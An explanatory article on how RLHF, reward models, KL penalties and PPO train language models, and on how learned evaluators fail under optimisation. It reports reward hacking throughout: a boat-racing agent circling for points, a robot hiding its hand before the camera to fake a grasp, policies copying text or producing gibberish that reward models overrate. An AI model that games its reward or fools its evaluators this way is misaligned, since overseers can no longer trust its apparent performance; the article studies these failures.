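# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation: how learned evaluators enter training and where they are weakest

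## What a learned evaluator is and why training needs one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. Developers show people pairs of responses and record which one they choose. They then fit a second model to predict these choices, and adjust the language model until its responses score well on the second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of choices without a separate scoring model, though its mathematics contains an implicit scoring rule. *Learned evaluator* here means any scoring rule that developers fit to data and then use to steer training, whether it is a separate model, DPO's implicit rule or another language model acting as judge. Training pushes the language model towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

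### From next-token probabilities to a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. The model is thus a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, which is called a *policy* in reinforcement learning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual simplification for statisticians, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the *reward* is a number for how good that response is to that prompt.

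Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a policy that continues text plausibly but does not necessarily answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so the policy learns to respond to prompts rather than write them.

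This kind of imitation takes no account of how much a mistake matters. Suppose a written response contains the word "large", and the policy gives it a probability of 0.3 because it rates "big" as likelier. The penalty on that token is the same as if the policy gave 0.3 to the correct dose of a drug because it rated a wrong dose as likelier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) similarly objected that imitation does not distinguish between inventing facts and choosing a different synonym. They added that it also puts probability on the poor demonstrations in the data. Good responses are also expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct response to imitate.

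### Rewards that people write by hand

One alternative to a learned evaluator is to write a formula for quality and train the policy to maximise it. This works for some tasks, such as mathematics problems with an answer to check or programs with tests to pass, but a poem has no such check. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of two leading models of early 2025 that were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets, and the other wrote a looser piece that played on the fish's three-second memory. It is hard to imagine a formula that would settle which poem is better.

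ROUGE, a long-standing formula for scoring summaries, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with people's choices between summaries. The two agreed about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models with only supervised fine-tuning. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the better models that the team had trained on human preferences.

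A hand-written reward can go wrong even where the goal seems simple. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players aim to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the players' aim. Instead, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

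The agent had found a very good strategy for the reward as written, so nothing had malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, which makes a goal easier to learn by rewarding steps towards it, but this one changed which strategy was best. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. They also gave an early warning that a reward function that a neural network extrapolates from similar games may have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

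Training uses a network to supply the reward because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having people judge all of it would be too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of their agents' behaviour and trained a network to predict the judgements for the rest. Such a network, called a *reward model*, gives each response a single score in place of a person's judgement.

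### Comparing rather than scoring

Reward models are trained mostly on *preference pairs*, each of which is a prompt with two responses, the preferred one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset called PRISM, in which someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Even in this clear case, the label doesn't record the reason. The preferred answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model could learn to favour any of these qualities. Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

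Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Earlier experiments outside AI had also favoured comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers. They randomly assigned each worker either to enter a number for every item or to pick the larger of two. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors in the same way. When judging distances between cities, workers who compared were wrong 17% of the time, while those who gave numbers were wrong 46% of the time. The median worker took 84 seconds to make the comparisons and 305 seconds to enter the numbers. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks, but the advantage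 was small in the two that had no true answer and so most resemble judging prose. Workers rating advertising taglines disagreed with one another 29% of the time when comparing and 31% when scoring; for the relevance of search results, the figures were 22% and 27%.

A comparison carries a single bit, so it does not record how strongly one response is preferred over another. Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice each count as one win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Improving one kind of response often makes another kind worse, and the data do not show which improvement is worth more.

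### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

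If the model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order.

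Only the difference between the two rewards affects the probability. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it can fail in several ways. The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap in reward is large, but real people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the rewards are. A deeper problem is that the formula equates the size of an improvement with how often people choose it. Nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one, and safe medical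 advice over unsafe advice, so the formula rates both improvements as about equally large.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested the model's fit by asking five people how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs. The sums clustered more tightly around the middle than the logistic curve would predict. This is weak evidence, since the payments were hypothetical and their spread also depends on which pairs the five people saw. The spelling example seems the stronger objection. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that it had been unclear why a model for predicting the results of games should suit responses, when people compare so few of the possible pairs. They prove that neural-network reward models of this type converge as data accumulate.

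### KL divergence

Once there is a reward model, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to raise its average reward. Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from the *reference policy*, a copy saved before preference training. They measure this movement with the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, with each response weighted by how often the trained policy gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

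Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. If training moves the policy to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Making a rare response common increases the divergence most. If the reference policy had given the first response only 1%, moving it to the same 90% would have produced a divergence of about 3.8 nats.

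Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is chosen by the developers. If the two responses have the same rewards as before, 1.5 and 0.5, and β is 1, staying at 50/50 scores 1.00. Moving to 90/10 raises the average reward to 1.4 but scores only 1.03 after the penalty, and 99/1 scores 0.85. The best split is 73/27, which scores 1.12. A smaller β would allow a larger move. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing into a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

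### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

That second reason matters because a reward model is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the developers want. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the word *overoptimisation* for pushing a metric so far that improving it further does no good or does harm. In RLHF, the reward and the true quality of the responses typically rise together for a while, and then quality falls as the reward keeps rising.

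Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, although both look like too much training. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples of the same task. Testing on new data reveals overfitting, but an overoptimised policy still earns high reward on new prompts. It may have learned to write long, confident answers that the reward model scores highly on any prompt but that don't help users. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, classes this as a fault of measurement, not generalisation. That seems right for the policy, but the reward model may itself have overfitted its preference pairs, and the policy can then exploit the resulting errors.

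### Where error enters

Errors can enter at four points: the human judgements, the reward model's fit to those judgements, the model's scoring of responses unlike any it was trained on, and the optimiser's search for high scores.

Every later step depends on people's preference judgements. The case for fitting a single reward to them rests on a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which holds only for preferences that are consistent in certain ways. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift during labelling, change with the wording of the question, and can be circular on complicated material. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of three rewards can agree with all three choices.

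A reward model can be poor even when the human judgements it is trained on are sound. Stiennon and colleagues note that their model had limited capacity and was trained on only a small amount of comparison data, from a fairly narrow range of summaries.

That narrow range causes another problem, because training changes the policy and the new policy produces outputs that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues saw this with the video game Pong when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Human error cannot explain this, because the comparisons in these runs came from the game's true score. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

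The optimiser's search adds a further error even when the reward model is right on average. If 100 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are random, as often too high as too low, the top-scoring response is the one it overrates most. With normally distributed errors, that response will be overrated by about two and a half standard deviations, and a wider search will find larger errors. Accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

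John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, divided the problem differently in his talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), presenting RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Lambert reports three kinds of error from the talk. *Approximation error* arises when the reward model cannot represent people's preferences however much data it has, perhaps because it is too small or because the Bradley-Terry assumption is too crude. *Estimation error* arises when the reward model overfits its limited data, and more preference pairs would reduce this error. *Optimisation error*, as Lambert describes it, arises when the policy trains too hard against the reward model. (In textbooks the term usually means the reverse, an optimiser that stops short of the best solution.) None of the three covers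 mistakes by the people who give the preferences. A reward model with unlimited capacity and data would reproduce those mistakes faithfully, and the policy would learn them.

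## Building the three-stage pipeline, 2017 to 2022

Five papers published between 2017 and 2022 turned RLHF from an experiment with simulated robots into a way of training general-purpose assistants. The method worked in all five, but each time the researchers also found early signs of an evaluator giving high scores to the wrong things.

### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the tasks' own rewards. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one "in which better things happen". They had a few lines of guidance for each task and took three to five seconds per answer. With 700 comparisons per robotics task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 comparisons per game the agents matched ordinary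 reinforcement learning in only some games. In Q*bert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

The team also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

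The same post describes a robot that fooled its evaluators. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat image and could not tell the difference. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth. The reward model had correctly predicted what people would choose, so the error lay in their judgments, and more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the trick.

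### Copying in summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Labellers picked the best of four responses at a time, so they didn't have to read a new prompt for every pair. Two of the tasks involved continuing a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. About 5,000 choices per task were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time.

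Training the model to summarise took 60,000 human choices between summaries. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Yet the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news.

The researchers offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that their instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The second is that checking whether a sentence appears in the article is quick, so labellers in a hurry may have rewarded copying for its own sake. The second explanation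 fits the evidence better, because labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human summary 89% of the time. The training did not capture the researchers' own notion of quality. In choices among four responses, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers only 38% to 46% of the time.

A bug in a code change then reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that the reward model scored lowest. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.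 They suggested a mechanism that would let any labeller stop the training, like the cord that stops the production line in Toyota's factories.

### Better labels

Much of the same team blamed the quality of the labels and tried again. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, in large batches. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the posters' by about five points, to about 65%.

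The reward model also favoured length more than people did. The team had labellers improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other people to choose between the versions. When the edits made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model each picked the improved version about 89% of the time. When the edits made it shorter, people picked the improved version about 76% of the time and the reward model about 65%.

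The researchers also tested the reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries, the smaller model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. It probably made this error because around two-thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, where a closing question is common. The larger model chose the original about three-quarters of the time.

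### General-purpose assistants

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to almost anything that customers asked of OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs, so the total was between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The resulting InstructGPT models ranged from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the responses of the smallest to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The final training stage of the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

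InstructGPT tended to hedge. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this and listed several factors and outcomes, although the pumpkin would most likely explode. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their instruction to labellers to reward "epistemic humility". Labellers may have favoured hedged answers in general, and the reward model would then have learned to do the same. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it closely resembles what happened with the copying in 2019, when people applied a reasonable instruction too broadly.

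For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the workers saw two responses. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response, while in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Roughly every week, the team updated its policies and preference models (its name for reward models) and had the crowdworkers talk to the new policies. Training on data from both tasks produced assistants that were very helpful and much less harmful. It also improved the two largest models on most standard tests of ability, but made small models worse.

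A preference model trained mainly on one of the two tasks did much worse than chance on the other, so its errors were systematic. The tasks can conflict, as when someone asks for a plan to rob a bank and a clear plan would be both helpful and harmful. Policies trained for helpfulness alone were therefore much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Mixing the two datasets largely solved the problem, but the team could do this only because it had thought to collect both.

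### Supervised fine-tuning

By 2022 the pipeline had settled into three stages: supervised fine-tuning, fitting a reward model to comparisons, and optimising the policy against that reward model. For InstructGPT, the first stage used about 13,000 prompts with responses for the model to imitate. Labellers had to write the earliest prompts because customers seldom submitted instructions to the original GPT-3.

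Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on this data for 16 passes. Its loss on examples held out from training showed that it began to overfit after the first pass, but its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, so they continued. They chose the final version by its reward-model score, which means the learned evaluator was used to select models before reinforcement learning began.

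### Collecting comparisons

In the second stage, developers sample several responses to each prompt and ask labellers to judge them. The guidance labellers receive varies widely. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. Before reading the post, their labellers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

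The instructions given to labellers can also differ from what the developers want. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They did so because deciding when a model should refuse a user involved difficult choices that they left to later work. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one they used to judge the final model.

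Even careful labellers often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, and those in the summarisation project on 72%, where guessing would give 50%. If all labellers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 73% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time. Some disagreement is surely a matter of taste, but not all of it. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time when they judged comparisons separately and about 95% after discussing them, although people who talk may also simply defer to one another. A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually bought one label per pair, because the same money then covered three times as many pairs. Later work found systematic biases in raters' choices, which averaging does not remove.

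### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the supervised model. The developers remove the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and replace it with a *scalar head*, a small layer that outputs one number. The network reads a prompt x with a response y and returns the reward r(x, y). For each preference pair, training minimises

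loss = −log σ(r(x, y chosen) − r(x, y rejected))

which is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with σ for the logistic function.

Suppose a labeller compares two answers to the cannonball question and chooses the hedged one. If the reward model scores it 0.9 and the direct answer 0.4, the predicted probability of this choice is σ(0.5), or 62%. Training pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of one minus that probability, here 0.38. The strength would be only 0.05 if the chosen answer had scored 3 points higher than the other, and 0.95 if it had scored 3 points lower. The labels to which the reward model assigned the lowest probability therefore change it most, and these include careless mistakes on easy pairs.

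Rankings create a further problem because one response can appear in as many as eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. The finished model predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agree about as often, so checking predictions against single labels could hardly reveal a better reward model.

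### Reward minus β times KL

In the third stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and nobody labels the results. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x))

where π is the probability under the policy and π_ref the probability under the reference policy, usually the supervised model. For a known reward, this objective has an exact solution, which DPO later exploited.

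When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward, its continuations of a novel turned into strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, but not to give incoherent text a low score.

How far the policy moves from the reference depends strongly on β. In three runs by Stiennon and colleagues with the same starting policy and reward model, the policy ended 3.8 nats from the reference with a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats away with 0.07 and 19 nats away with 0.05, so halving the penalty increased the distance fivefold. When the team weakened the penalty much further, people liked the summaries less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to their preferences.

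Even with the penalty, InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's skill at reading comprehension and translation. Raising the penalty's weight, β, reduced the reward without fully restoring that skill. Ouyang and colleagues had more success adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text.

### How PPO works

The reward model scores a finished response, but the policy produces it one token at a time, so the training algorithm has to determine which tokens to make more likely. The early robotics and Atari experiments used older algorithms, and the language papers from 2019 used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between sampling a batch of behaviour and making several passes over it. Standard policy gradient methods adjusted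 the policy only once per sample, which is wasteful when samples are hard to obtain.

First, the policy writes its responses, and the program stores the probability the policy gave to each token. Each token then receives a penalty of β times the log of the ratio of that probability to the reference policy's. These penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

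A *value network* reads the response up to each point and predicts how much reward is still to come. It supplies a standard for comparison, because a score of 1.2 is good news for a prompt where the policy usually earns 0.8 and bad news where it usually earns 2. Each token's surprise, δ, is the reward it received plus the new prediction minus the old one. Its *advantage* is its own surprise plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

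A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

A token gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction when λ is 0, and for everything that follows when λ is 1. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95.

Training then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, but only up to a limit. If ρ is a token's present probability divided by its stored probability, PPO maximises, in the form given by *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024),

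min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the two bounds. The original experiments used an ε of 0.2, as *Recent advances in applying deep reinforcement learning for flow control* (2023) reports, so a token gains nothing from moving more than 20% in the favoured direction before the policy samples again. The advantages describe the policy that wrote the responses, and they become unreliable as the policy changes.

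### One prompt through one update

Suppose the prompt is the cannonball question, and the policy, partway through training, answers "It probably explodes", which we treat as three tokens for simplicity. The reward model gives this answer a score of 1.2, and β is 0.05, as in the summarisation runs. The other numbers here are invented.

| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Reward received | Predicted reward before the token | Advantage |
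|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| probably | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| explodes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The policy is now four times as likely as the reference to write "probably", so that token receives a penalty of 0.05 × ln 4, or 0.07. "Explodes" is slightly less likely than under the reference, so it receives a bonus of 0.01, plus the score of 1.2. The total reward for the response is 1.14.

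The advantages are calculated backwards from the last token. Before "explodes", the value network predicted 1.00 and the actual return was 1.21, so the surprise is 0.21. At "probably", the prediction rose from 0.80 to 1.00, but the token incurred a penalty of 0.07, leaving a surprise of 0.13. Adding 95% of the later 0.21 gives an advantage of 0.33. "It" had no surprise of its own, so its advantage is 95% of 0.33, or 0.31.

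PPO now makes four passes over the batch. The stored probability of "probably" is 0.40, so its ceiling is 0.48. If the first three passes raise it to 0.43, 0.46 and 0.49, this response gives the word no further push on the fourth. The clip limits movement only in the favoured direction, so it would not block a correction if updates for other responses had instead lowered the probability to 0.28. The ratio would then be 0.7, and the minimum would select the unclipped product, 0.7 × 0.33, because it is smaller than the clipped one, 0.8 × 0.33. The unclipped product still grows with the probability, so training would push the word back up.

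The value network learns from the same batch. Its prediction for the prompt alone moves from 0.80 towards 1.11, the sum of the old prediction and the advantage. The next time the policy gives this answer, the advantage will be smaller, and only a higher-scoring answer will be reinforced as strongly. The policy then writes new responses and the cycle repeats. In Stiennon and colleagues' larger run, which used a million summaries in batches of 256, the cycle repeated about 3,900 times.

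"Probably" received the largest advantage because the value network predicted a higher score once the word appeared. Neither a person nor the reward model had scored the word by itself. In both the summarisation project and InstructGPT, the value network began as a copy of the reward model, so it would have started with any bias towards hedging that the reward model had. If labellers had rewarded caution too freely, this process would make the policy use "probably" more often.

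### Two preference models from one dataset

The reward can rise while quality falls, so Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate preference model to each. They trained policies against one, the train preference model, and used the other, the test preference model, only to score those policies. Both scores should rise if a policy improves, but the train score should rise more if the policy exploits accidents in the train model's half of the data.

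The two scores stayed close until the policy had produced about 150,000 responses during reinforcement learning. After that, the train preference model scored the policy higher on average than the test preference model did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the divergence, which took the policy further from the responses people had compared.

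A gap between the two preference models' scores is good evidence of overfitting, but similar scores are weak evidence of quality because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers judging the same models. If those workers overvalued long or confident answers, both preference models would learn to score such answers highly, and a policy that exploited this bias would raise both scores. The figure of 150,000 is also specific to that experiment, in which each preference model was trained on only half the data. One trained on all of it would probably have stayed reliable for longer.

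### Responses that nobody has compared

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on fewer than 65,000 comparisons, then used it to score a million new summaries from a policy that changed throughout training. Fewer than a quarter of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and those policies had been trained against earlier reward models that had their own errors. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were also between responses from supervised policies.

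Average accuracy may not reveal the resulting errors. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on about 70% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model and 62% of pairs from the final policy. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71% to 60%, because two good summaries are hard to tell apart, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the reward model got worse. An average also hides the few responses that the reward model greatly overrates. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, attributed the endless volleys in Pong to this kind of overrating.

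Collecting new comparisons during training helps, at least on harder tasks. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarisation, labellers preferred the resulting summaries about two-thirds of the time to those of a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. It made no difference on the two style tasks. Weekly updates like those at Anthropic serve the same purpose. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move between rounds, and from 2022 researchers began to measure how much movement is too much. Neither new comparisons nor the penalty removes the underlying difficulty that developers need responses from a policy trained with a reward model to find out where that reward model is wrong.

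## Measuring how reward models fail under optimisation, from 2022

People have to judge responses from many stages of training to find the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, and detecting small changes in quality takes many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this work by replacing the human judges with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the *gold* reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised responses against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

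### A reward model in place of people

The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. They shifted all the scores so that the policy's average score was zero before optimisation.

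Since the gold model is right by definition, any gap between the two scores comes from what the proxy failed to learn. The design leaves out mistakes by human labellers, which real reward models also inherit. The gold model sometimes gives odd scores. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten responses, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a muddled answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

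### Best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies either with PPO or with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n sampling involves no training, and a larger n means stronger optimisation against the proxy.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

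The formula above follows from ranking all the policy's possible responses by proxy score. A drawn response that outranks a fraction u of the policy's output is selected if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1). It could be any of the n draws, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The formula is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, or an upper limit if responses can tie. Choosing the better of two responses gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 and the best of 60,000 gives 10. Each further nat requires almost three times as many samples.

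### Two curves that rise and fall

In both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α determines how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β determines how fast the gains shrink. Both differ between the two methods and between proxies.

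For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gold score there is 1.25. Reaching it would take about 1,400 samples per prompt. At d = 5, or 25 nats, the gold score is back at zero, its value before optimisation. Nobody would reach that point by sampling in this example, because it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

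PPO has no such natural limit. The slope of its curve is α − β ln d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.8 at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and the score falls back to zero at 148 nats. The formula must fail very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope. In general, best-of-n has lost all its gains by four times the KL of its peak, and PPO by about 7.4 times, so the decline under PPO is more gradual.

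The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the earlier results, which many curves would have fitted. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

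PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Best-of-n only selects from what the policy already produces, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of that movement may have nothing to do with reward. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

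### Size, data and the KL penalty

Optimising against larger proxies gave higher gold scores. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, except in PPO, where a single value of α fitted every size and only β fell, so a larger proxy barely changed the early gains but made them last longer.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The effect of data on α and β was too irregular to describe with a formula, a problem researchers returned to in 2026.

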